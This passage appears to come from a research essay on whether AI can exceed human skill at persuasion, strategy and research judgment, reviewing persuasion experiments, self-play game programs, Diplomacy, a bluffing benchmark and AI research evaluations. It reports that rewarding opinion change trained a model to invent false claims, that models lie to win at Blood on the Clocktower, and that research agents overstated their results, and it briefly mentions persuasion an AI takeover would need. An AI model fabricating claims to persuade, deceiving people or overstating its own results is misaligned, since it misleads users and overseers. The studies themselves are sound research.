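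The false claims look more like a by-product of making many claims than a cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A developer might therefore be able to penalise false claims without losing much persuasiveness, although the researchers didn't test this.

Without such a penalty, listeners' reactions are unlikely to discourage false claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked listeners whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally persuasive. A change of opinion therefore measures persuasion but is a very poor proxy for honest argument, and RL that rewards it gives a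 model no reason to be accurate. In the persuasion game described earlier, such a reward taught a model to invent many more claims.

### Practising on simulated listeners

Simulated listeners cost almost nothing to run and are always available, so a model can practise on them millions of times. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), researchers used RL to train a 3-billion-parameter model to persuade one listener, a version of Llama. The model became much more persuasive, including to listeners based on two other companies' models, but remained less persuasive than leading models. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) also reports success with listener models that were not used in training.

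These results show that the persuaders weren't just exploiting one model's quirks, but the gains may still not carry over to people, because all language models learn from similar text and may share weaknesses that people don't have. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) warns that simulated listeners can be biased, drift out of character and react to small changes in their instructions.

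*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated listeners with real ones. People talked to GPT-5 and reported their belief after every message. About half barely changed their belief, while the rest shifted a lot early on and then moved partway back. Models simply told to act as listeners did not reproduce these patterns and were too easily swayed by a naive persuader.

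The researchers then built a more structured simulated listener. It breaks each message into separate claims, uses them to update a small network of connected beliefs, and writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs. A model judge scored its conversations 81 out of 100 for how human they seemed, against 80 for real people and about 65 for the ordinary simulated listener. That score has the usual weaknesses of a model judge. The study also found that changing the simulated listener changed which of the leading models looked most persuasive, so at least some simulated listeners must rank persuaders wrongly. RL would train a model towards whatever worked on its particular listener.

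The learned predictor is the more promising substitute for now, because it learned from people and its gains held up when tested on people. A persuader trained on simulated listeners could also be tested on people, and this wouldn't be expensive. If training had raised its effect by 2.3 points, about 670 conversations with the trained version and 670 with the original would probably be enough to detect the increase.

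### AI against expert persuaders

The *Science* study compared models only with one another, but a 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues compared leading models with people in 18,978 conversations. The researchers chose the human baseline with unusual care. One group was the top tenth of 1,154 members of the public who had competed in a persuasion tournament. The researchers selected this group using one set of conversations and tested it on another, so luck in the tournament couldn't inflate its results.

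Another group consisted of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues they expected to argue best, spent about eight hours preparing, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Forty-three of them returned after coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. A further group consisted of professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

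| Human persuaders | Shift in listeners' opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Every lead in the table is statistically significant. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could have been chance. In the experiments with the public and the debaters, the researchers also estimated each person's effect separately, and no one's was above the AI's average.

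Normally the AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made one version wait as long as a debater and write about as much, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6. This rules out even a 2-point difference, so it is good evidence that the two were about equally persuasive.

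The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the human and AI groups in these experiments, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This is only a correlation, and slowing the AI changed several things at once, but it fits the *Science* study's finding that information accounts for most of the persuasive effect.

AI was also better than human canvassers at getting people to donate money. Listeners received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The experiment compared Claude Opus 4.6 with canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. A conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence relative to the control group, and a conversation with Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, over three times as much. The researchers did not slow the AI down in this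 experiment, so the result doesn't show how much of its success depended on speed.

### What this shows about training past human skill

The researchers in the 2026 study gave the models instructions on how to persuade but did not train them to do it. The study therefore shows that a model can out-persuade experts without a reward for changing people's minds, as far as anyone outside the companies knows, though developers' training on human preferences may have rewarded convincing answers. It can't show how much more persuasive a model would become if it were rewarded for changing people's minds.

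Whether the result counts against the human-data ceiling depends on how we treat speed. Speed matters to someone deciding whether to worry about AI persuasion, because a real campaign has no reason to slow its AI down. But the ceiling is a claim about strength, and at equal speed the AI was no more persuasive than the best people. That comparison wasn't perfectly matched. The slowed AI had more chances to persuade, because its conversations lasted 6.4 turns against the debaters' 4.7. However, its instructions had worked best for long, detailed messages, and a different approach might suit short ones better.

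Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The study doesn't refute this, because giving a few pence of an unexpected bonus to charity is hardly against anyone's interests. It supports their view that computers' main advantage is speed, but suggests that speed matters a great deal in persuasion by text.

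### Where the signal is weak

A rating taken straight after a conversation rewards changes that may not last. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted listeners again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

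A developer could instead reward lasting changes of opinion, but the signal would be much weaker. If differences between conversations shrink as much as the average effect does, measuring the reward after a month would require about six times as many conversations. Measuring it after ten months would require about fifty times as many, or more than 100 million instead of 2.3 million.

Rewarding a model for single conversations can also encourage it to persuade people in ways that make them trust it less later. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz while a partner, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human partners earned money for persuading them. People followed Claude 67.5% of the time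 and human partners 59.9% of the time, but Claude's lead fell from about 13 percentage points on the first question by about 1 point with each further question.

Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. When it argued for the right one, the decline was smaller and not statistically significant. After people had confidently rejected one of its false arguments, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. There was no such drop for human partners. The other model in the study, DeepSeek v3, showed a similar decline and was not significantly more persuasive than people overall. These were older models and the human partners were not experts, so the size of the lead is weak evidence about current systems. The decline matters more, because a reward based on one conversation does not measure how that conversation affects the next.

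The listeners in these experiments were also unusual. They were paid to take part, and in the 2026 study they typically stayed for 14 minutes. Without payment, most people would probably leave a chat with a stranger about tax policy sooner. The listeners also didn't know the persuader, whereas people often take advice from friends and doctors because they already trust them. Almost all of the conversations were typed. Moore and colleagues found that AI could persuade people by voice too, but they tested only 24 such conversations and had no human persuaders for comparison. Canvassers who are persuasive in person may be much less persuasive when they have to type. In the 2026 study, human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply, which may have slowed them further.

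The stakes were low as well. Changing a rating costs nothing, and the most anyone could give away was £1. Persuading someone to hand over their savings or break the law could take quite different skills, and an ethical experiment can't supply a reward for it. (How much persuasion an AI takeover would need is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

### Whether evolution has left room for improvement

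Another argument for a ceiling is that natural selection may have brought human persuasion close to the best possible, because people who could win allies and partners by talking probably had more children. On this view, a perfect persuader would be only slightly better than a charismatic human. There was no similar selection for skill at chess or higher mathematics, which could explain why computers passed people so easily in those fields.

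The argument is weaker than it sounds, because evolution could only improve persuasion within the limits of a human body. Nobody can recall dozens of relevant statistics and write 300 words about them in a second. AI's advantage is in this kind of recall and speed. Evolution also favoured skill at persuading familiar people face to face, which may not help much in a typed conversation with a stranger about carbon emissions.

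Selection would have acted on listeners too, since people who believed everything they heard would have done badly. Our resistance to persuasion may have evolved to deal with human persuaders, in which case a very different kind of persuader could get past it. Or it may be general enough to limit any persuader, and AI will soon reach that limit. Among listeners who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. So the human persuaders had not reached the limit, but about half of the opponents still did not support the policy after talking to the AI.

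The coached debaters were twice as persuasive as ordinary members of the public. A little preparation shouldn't matter that much if evolution had brought everyone close to the maximum. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that individuals' true persuasiveness varied by less than a point or so within each group. This suggests that natural talent differs little between people, as the evolutionary argument would predict, and that most of the difference comes from knowledge, practice and incentives. An AI can acquire much more knowledge and practice than a person can.

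The best evidence for the evolutionary argument is the tie at human speed, which we would expect if the debaters were near the limit for short messages. We would also expect it if the model had learned to persuade from human writing and nobody had trained it to go further. A developer could test these explanations by training a model with real changes of opinion as the reward, while holding it to human speed and length. If the trained model beat the coached debaters, they were not at the limit. Detecting a 2-point lead would take about 880 conversations on each side, fewer than the coached debaters have already held.

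## Strategy, and what superhuman play in games shows

Strategy means choosing actions whose results depend on what other people choose, often without knowing what they know or intend. AI systems have beaten the best human players at several games of this kind, including games with bluffing and hidden information. Most of these systems learned without human examples, through *self-play*, improving by playing against copies of themselves. Self-play works best when two players have exactly opposite interests. It hasn't been enough in games with alliances and promises, and strategy in business or politics lacks other things that games provide.

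### Why self-play works when two players have opposite interests

In self-play, the opponent is exactly as strong as the learner. The learner therefore wins about half its games at every level of skill, so RL always has wins to compare with losses. The rules of the game determine who won, so they serve as the verifier. Nobody has to recognise a good move, so a judge's skill can't limit the player.

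Two-player games also give self-play a goal that doesn't depend on how people play. In an *equilibrium*, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If a game is symmetric and one side's gain is the other's loss, two players using the same equilibrium strategy each get zero on average. No other strategy can beat it, because a player could then gain by switching. An equilibrium strategy in such a game therefore can't lose on average to any opponent, even one who knows the strategy in full.

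In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time. This breaks even on average against any opponent, including one who always plays rock. Poker is different because many mistakes, such as calling a large bet with a hopeless hand, lose money even against an equilibrium strategy. A system that plays close to equilibrium can wait for its opponents to make such mistakes.

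*Regret matching* is a simple way to approach an equilibrium through self-play. After each round, the learner works out how much better each alternative move would have done, and adds this "regret" to a running total. It then plays each move in proportion to its total, counting negative totals as zero. Suppose the learner plays rock in the first round and its opponent plays paper:

| Move | Result against paper | Regret | Chance of playing it next |
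|---|---|---|---|
| Rock (played) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Paper | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Scissors | +1 | 2 | 2/3 |

In the second round, the learner never plays rock. If the opponent learns the same way, it will soon exploit the learner's new preference for scissors, and the two strategies will keep changing in response to each other. But each player's average strategy over all rounds approaches the equilibrium, which is to play each move a third of the time. The average regret per round shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds halves the guaranteed maximum error.

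### Poker

Poker programs extend this method by keeping separate regrets for each situation a player can face. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 such situations, so programs group similar ones.

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus, which played this game against four leading professionals in January 2017. It first computed a rough strategy through self-play. During each hand, it worked out a more detailed strategy for the current situation, and overnight it filled gaps that the professionals' bets had revealed. Across 120,000 hands, it won an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.) Luck can't plausibly explain this margin over so many hands.

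Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played the six-player game in 2019. In one test, it played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13. After a correction that removed much of the luck, it won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands with a standard error of 2.5, so the 95% interval just includes zero. In another test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands with a standard error of 1.5. Together these results are good evidence that Pluribus was better than the professionals, but much weaker than the evidence from Libratus. Computing Pluribus's basic strategy would have cost about $144 on rented computers.

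Pluribus won at six-player poker, even though equilibrium play isn't guaranteed to avoid losing with that many players. One likely reason is that poker forbids players to make deals, so a program can do well without understanding how people cooperate.

### Stratego and other games with more hidden information

In two-player poker, an opponent starts with one of 1,225 possible hands, and a computer can consider them all. In the board game Stratego, each player sets up 40 pieces whose identities the other player can't see, and there are more than 10^33 possible arrangements. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that DeepMind's program DeepNash reached the top three on an online Stratego platform. DeepNash did not clearly pass the best players.

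*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that played 163 million games against itself. The paper first appeared as a preprint, and *Nature* published the work in September 2026. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) quotes an account of two ideas that made the self-play effective. In games with hidden information, self-play tends to cycle through the same strategies, much as the two rock-paper-scissors learners did. Ataraxos therefore made large changes to its strategy early in training and small ones later.

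It also learned to search ahead during a game. A second neural network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces from how they have moved. Before each move, the program samples plausible arrangements from these predictions, plays out its candidate moves in each, and picks a move based on the results.

In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had ranked first for over 600 weeks. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* records 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. If the two had been equally strong, Ataraxos would have had about a 1 in 3,900 chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games. Niemeijer knew the program's strategy would not change between games, so he could look for weaknesses in it. At the world championship that August, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Stratego, l'IA Ataraxos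 bat le champion pour 8 000 dollars* (2026).

The strongest human Stratego players usually beat one another only narrowly, which Max Roelofs, three times runner-up at the world championship, attributes to the risks that players have to take. Ataraxos played far above their level, so close results among the best people are poor evidence that they have reached the limit. The analogy with forecasting elections is imperfect, because Stratego has no dice and all the uncertainty comes from the opponent's choices, which a good player can partly infer.

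The cost of training has also fallen sharply. Ataraxos needed 16 graphics processors for a week and 4 more for four days, which cost under $8,000. Its developers estimate that training DeepNash would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices.

Search has also worked in Fog of War chess, a hidden-information game in which players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) reports that the program Obscuro was significantly stronger than both the best previous program and human players, including the world's best.

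### A direct comparison of imitation and self-play

The history of one program tests the human-data ceiling more directly, because its developer first trained it on human games and later trained a successor without them. Generals.io is an online game in which two players spread armies across a grid and try to capture each other's general. Players see only the cells near their own territory. Straka's *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* tells how successive versions did on the public ranking:

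| Training | Approximate rank |
|---|---|
| Imitation of 16,320 games involving strong players | Top 150 |
| The same, then self-play | Top 100 |
| The same, with rewards for gaining territory and armies, and a pool of past versions as opponents | Top 25 |
| Self-play from scratch, with far more games | First |

The imitation stage produced a rating of 61, although every game in its data included a player rated at least 70. Self-play then improved on imitation, but it settled into an extremely aggressive style that good defenders could beat. So self-play can get stuck at a human level too. Straka first got past this limit by adding rewards by hand. The final version needed neither the human games nor the added rewards, because its simulator was much faster. A developer with enough simulated games can therefore do without human games, but the comparison doesn't show that the human data did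 harm, because the final version also used a different kind of neural network.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent whose final version trained for seven days on four graphics processors. Its reward depended only on whether it won or lost, although its self-play games lasted about 730 turns on average. The developers first placed the two generals close together to make early wins possible, then gradually moved them apart.

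Over two months of public play, the agent won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games and led all ten weekly rankings. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, by 189 games to 67, and another top player, shimatetsu, by 32 to 18. The second result is less conclusive, since the lower bound on the agent's true win rate against shimatetsu is only 51%.

Some of this advantage may come from speed. Players have half a second for each move, which is plenty for a small neural network but very little for a person. Ataraxos is better evidence of superior strength, because Stratego players take turns and have time to think.

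The agent also seems to have learned to infer what it can't see. Straka and colleagues found that one part of the network tended to focus on the area where the opponent's general was hidden, though nobody had trained it to find the general. After the two armies had met, but before the general was visible, this part picked the right one of 64 areas on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for random guessing.

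These programs did not need unusual training methods. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared algorithms over more than 7,000 training runs and found that methods designed for hidden information did no better than ordinary RL. The Generals.io agent used PPO, an algorithm also widely used to train language models.

But none of these programs has computed an exact equilibrium, so the guarantee applies to them only approximately. In 2023, researchers trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and the new program won more than 97% of their games even though it did not play well. Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) describes play that easily defeats the AI but would lose to relative newcomers. A system can therefore be superhuman against every opponent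 it normally meets and still lose to one that has learned its weaknesses.

### Why Diplomacy is different

The board game Diplomacy puts seven players on a map of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, write their orders in secret, and then reveal them all at once. An attack usually needs help from another country's army, but no promise is binding.

An equilibrium protects a player much less in a game with seven players. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. When there are only two players and their interests are opposed, this is enough to protect each from the other. With seven, two players can change together and both gain at a third's expense. One player changing alone can also ruin another, even though the change doesn't help the player who makes it.

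A game can also have many incompatible equilibria. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and pass safely only if both keep left or both keep right. Copies of one system might learn through self-play always to keep left and never crash into each other, but the system would crash every time on a road where people keep right. More self-play wouldn't help, because the system already drives perfectly among its copies. In Diplomacy, similar conventions might include which opening moves signal friendship, or how long an alliance normally lasts.

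Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook AI Research found this problem in 2021. Their self-play program was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the seven-player game without conversation, it learned a strategy that was incompatible with the play of programs that had started from human data.

Meta's later program Cicero, which could negotiate, dealt with this by tying its planning to human behaviour. It worked in four steps:

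1. A model trained on human games predicted every player's orders from the board and the conversation so far.
2. A planning algorithm looked for better orders, while assuming that everyone would stay fairly close to what a person would do.
3. A language model trained on messages from about 40,000 human games wrote messages that fitted the planned orders.
4. Filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or gave too much away.

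The planning step makes the probability of each order proportional to

(probability that a human would choose it) × e^(value/λ),

where the value estimates how well the order will turn out, and λ sets how strongly the plan stays tied to human behaviour. Suppose a human player would support an ally 80% of the time and attack the ally 20% of the time, and the program values the attack one unit more highly. With λ = 10, it attacks 22% of the time, almost as a person would. With λ = 1, it attacks 40% of the time, and with λ = 0.25, 93%. This is the same idea as penalizing a language model for moving too far from its starting version.

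In 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. This is strong play but not superhuman, especially in a league that wasn't made up of champions. Each round of negotiation lasted only about five minutes, which may have helped a program that could write to six people at once.

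The formula lets the program depart from human habits when the expected gain is large enough, so the human data did not limit it to an average human level. Another Meta team added RL to the same approach and used it for Diplomacy without conversation. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players, two versions of its program, Diplodocus, came first and third in the ratings.

That result suggests much of Cicero's strength could have come from its moves. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested this in 2024 by having people play against Cicero in about two dozen games, which took over 200 hours of the players' time. They labelled messages and orders to identify lies and persuasion between players. Cicero consistently outplayed people but was poor at deception and persuasion, so they concluded that it relied more on tactics than on communication. Cicero is therefore weak evidence that AI can surpass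 people at building and using alliances. However, its language model is very old by today's standards, and current models are far better at persuading real people.

### Language models in games of negotiation and deception

Cicero was built only for Diplomacy, but a general language model can play from a written description of the rules. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) presented software that lets any language model play the full game, including negotiation. After its developers improved how the software describes the board, even a 24-billion-parameter model could reliably finish games without special training. Larger models generally played better, but the experiments compared models with one another, so they don't show how any would do against skilled people.

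*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) used a model judge to label the tactics in messages from human games, and found that some tactics were strongly linked to success. This doesn't prove that the tactics cause success, because good players may use them when they are already winning. Language models negotiated differently from people, and fine-tuning brought them closer to the human style. That could help a model cooperate with people, since cooperation is easier when everyone follows the same conventions.

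The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel tested newer language models on bluffing in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (2026). The models play Blood on the Clocktower, a party game in which a small evil team hides among the good players. The evil players know one another. Each day, everyone votes on whom to execute, and each night, the Demon, who leads the evil team, kills someone. The good team wins if it executes the Demon in time.

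Patel ran 386 games, each between a good team made up of copies of one model and an evil team made up of copies of another. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the best player. It was about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out seven months earlier. The Elo system turns a difference of d points into an expected win rate:

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For 430 points, this gives 92%.

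Some of the plays involved planning several days ahead. In one game, Astra's Demon pretended to be the Investigator, a good character who gets information about who is evil. An evil teammate, whose power didn't depend on staying alive, privately suggested that the Demon accuse it. The village executed the teammate, and a good player later confirmed that the teammate had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player at the table, and the evil team won.

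Patel did not compare the models with human players. Elo ratings measure only differences, so adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would not change any predicted result. A gain of 430 points could therefore have taken the models from poor to average by human standards, or from good to superhuman. The teams also consisted of identical copies, which may find it easier to guess one another's plans than a mixed group would. As the driving example suggests, this could make them look better at cooperating than they would be with people.

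The improvement is still relevant to transfer, because these were general models and nothing in Patel's account suggests that their developers trained them on the game. If they didn't, ordinary progress in language models brought a large gain in bluffing and detecting bluffs.

### What games supply that the world does not

Self-play relies on several conditions that rarely hold together outside games:

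- **Fixed rules.** A Stratego player can't buy extra pieces or persuade the organisers to change how the flag works. Companies and governments often win by changing the rules or finding moves that nobody had considered.
- **A score.** Everyone agrees who won a game. After a war or a merger, people can disagree for decades about whether the strategy succeeded.
- **An accurate simulator.** Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 real games in theirs, and every cell matched on every turn. Nobody can check a simulated economy this way.
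- **Millions of repetitions.** A company that could try 1,000 strategies a year would need 163,000 years to match the number of games that Ataraxos played.

The simulator is probably the most important of these, since a good one would also make the repetitions easy. A bad one would lead to a form of overoptimisation. If simulated competitors never responded to price cuts, a system trained by self-play would learn to cut prices all the time, and its strategy would fail as soon as real competitors responded. Language models can simulate customers and competitors, but these simulations have the same weaknesses as the simulated listeners in persuasion research.

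The developers of Ataraxos are more hopeful about practical use. In *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026), Gabriele Farina, the study's senior author, points out that real problems with hidden information also have too many possibilities to list. The article suggests that the methods could help with military manoeuvres, business negotiations and cybersecurity.

The results from games apply better to some of these examples than to others. An attacker and a defender on a computer network have nearly opposite interests, and developers can build a copy of the network for the system to practice on. In a business negotiation, both sides can usually gain, so the guarantee for two-player zero-sum games doesn't apply, and the system also has to understand what the other side considers fair. The two sides in a military campaign have largely opposed interests, but the rules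 are uncertain, and the politics of alliances is more like Diplomacy than Stratego.

Three facts support extending the inference from games to strategy in the world. First, programs learned to bluff and to reason about hidden intentions by playing themselves, although it was once plausible that only experience with people could teach these skills. Second, the training methods are more general than the players they produce. InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026) reports that the Ataraxos team used the same design to beat three world champions at a shorter form of Stratego, beat the best programs at the Chinese card game dou dizhu, and master the cooperative card game Hanabi. Third, general language models are getting better at strategic games without a separate simulator for each one.

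However, every success at self-play came from a field that researchers had chosen partly because it was easy to simulate, so these successes are little evidence about fields that are hard to simulate. A trained player is also extremely narrow. Ataraxos can't advise a general, and it would need new training to play even a moderately different board game. Of the games discussed here, Diplomacy most resembles politics, and there self-play needed human data to produce a player that could work with people.

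There is therefore strong evidence that human data doesn't set a ceiling on strategic skill in general, but the evidence is weak that AI can be trained past human level at strategy in the open world. Human champions were far from the best possible play in Stratego, and there is no obvious reason why generals or chief executives should be closer to the best possible decisions, since they get far less practice and feedback. But without a realistic simulator of such work, developers have to hope that skill at many different games will transfer, or train on the few real outcomes they can collect.

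Evaluators could measure such transfer by giving general models and expert players the rules of a newly invented game and the same amount of time to prepare. The game should have several players who can make deals, and each table should mix people with AI so that copies of one model can't rely on understanding one another. A model that kept winning across dozens of such games would have the kind of strategic skill that business and politics require, which doesn't depend on millions of practice rounds.

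## Research judgment, and the choice of questions and experiments

A program can immediately verify a proof or measure how well a newly trained model does on a test. Research also requires judgments that a program can't settle and nobody can check for a long time, such as whether a question is worth asking, which experiment to run first, when to give up on an idea, and whether a paper claims more than its results support. Researchers often call skill at these judgments *research taste*.

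Some of these judgments are easier to check than others. The result of a small experiment may show within hours whether it was worth running, and another team can repeat a study to check whether it overstated its results. The choice of question is the hardest to check, because the value of an answer may not be clear for decades and nobody sees what the same researchers would have found if they had asked a different question.

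AI now beats experts at choosing experiments when a program scores every attempt. It has done much worse when it had to invent a new method or produce a paper worth publishing.

### Choosing experiments for a fixed problem

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests the choice of experiments separately from the skill of carrying them out. Its eight AI research tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data and predicting people's preferences. The model or person being tested describes an experiment in words. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, then writes the code, runs the experiment on a single graphics processor and reports the score. The agent isn't told whether a person or a model wrote the description. The cycle repeats until the experiments have used 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours have passed. The final score comes from test data that the model or person being tested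 never sees.

For the human baseline, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read about the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and didn't allow them to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

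The main measure is the *compute multiplier*:

processor time the expert needed to reach a score / processor time the model needed to reach it.

This comparison uses the final score of whichever side did worse. If the best expert finishes with a certain score after 40 hours and a model reaches that score after 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. On this definition, doubling a researcher's taste is worth as much as running every experiment twice as fast.

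Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts, including their pay. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

The baseline favours the humans in one respect, because it uses the best expert attempt on each task, which may have been lucky, while each model's score is an average over six attempts. But each task had only about three experts, so the best of them may not be among the best in the world. The result is therefore good evidence that Opus 5.5 chooses experiments better than a typical expert on tasks like these, but weaker evidence that it chooses better than the very best researchers. There were also only eight tasks, and the multipliers often differed between them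 by a factor of ten or more.

The three-month doubling describes speed. Jaffe and Sherburn also measured the quality of the final result, by how far each model's final score rose above a simple starting solution, relative to the expert's. This measure has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two trends are compatible because progress on a task usually slows over time. Suppose an expert reaches 90% of their final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 for the last 10%. A model that reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours is only 11% ahead of the expert at that point, but its compute multiplier is 2.

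### What the score leaves out

Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves, so their test doesn't measure whether a model can pick one worth solving. The tasks also came with a fast and accurate score, which researchers often lack. To see how much this helped, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the scores from the models on four tasks. The multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Neither fall was statistically significant with only four tasks. The experts had worked with the scores, so they might have done worse without them too.

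Models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was real. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores, because part of the process is random. In the strongest human attempts, the experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A final score on hidden data limited the damage from such mistakes in this test, but they could lead to false claims in a published paper.

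Jaffe and Sherburn had another model search the literature and classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. It found that no model had invented anything new. Weaker models mostly adjusted the settings of known methods, and stronger ones mostly combined known methods or, less often, altered them. But doing well didn't require invention. Of the experts' own submissions, 20% adjusted settings, 72% combined known methods and 8% altered one. The limit of 40 hours on one processor may leave little room for new ideas, so the test can't show whether people would be better than AI at coming up with them.

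### Inventing a method and writing a paper

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a more demanding test by Epoch AI of whether a model could discover a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that it had never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of processor time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

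A published technique is a hard baseline, because people publish their successes and usually say little about failed ideas. A human team with the same budget might not have matched it either. The evaluation also used only one technique. Fable 5's 2% may be a particularly poor guide to what AI can do, because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on whole research projects. They used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was how to control a language model's persona, and the other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given unfamiliar data. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for experiments.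 An author of each original paper then graded the agents' paper as a conference reviewer would.

Both authors rejected the agents' work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including fixing faulty machines and running hundreds of experiments. The authors even found the agents' initial ideas similar to their own. The problems came later:

- **The agents gave up on ideas too early.** In the project on tables, the agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, using small tests and artificial data. If a small test has a 30% chance of detecting that an approach works, it will miss a good approach 70% of the time.
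- **They stopped too early.** Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, although their own reviews still said the papers weren't good enough.
- **They didn't act on criticism.** AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.

These agents did not invent or hide results, and often abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them. But one agent overstated a negative finding. After a few signals from inside the model failed to help, the agent concluded that no such signal could help, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

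The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. However, they saw most of the same failures when they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. This time, the agent spent its whole budget in just over two days, leaving little for writing the paper.

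### Why the results don't conflict

The studies gave the AI different amounts of help and compared it with different people.

| Study | What the AI received | What it had to produce | Human baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | A fixed problem and a score for each attempt | A better solution, by any permitted method | Best of at least two experts, on the same budget | AI 2.3 times as efficient |
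| Owen and Bye | A problem with a measurable goal | A new training technique | A successful published technique | 15% and 2% of the human gain |
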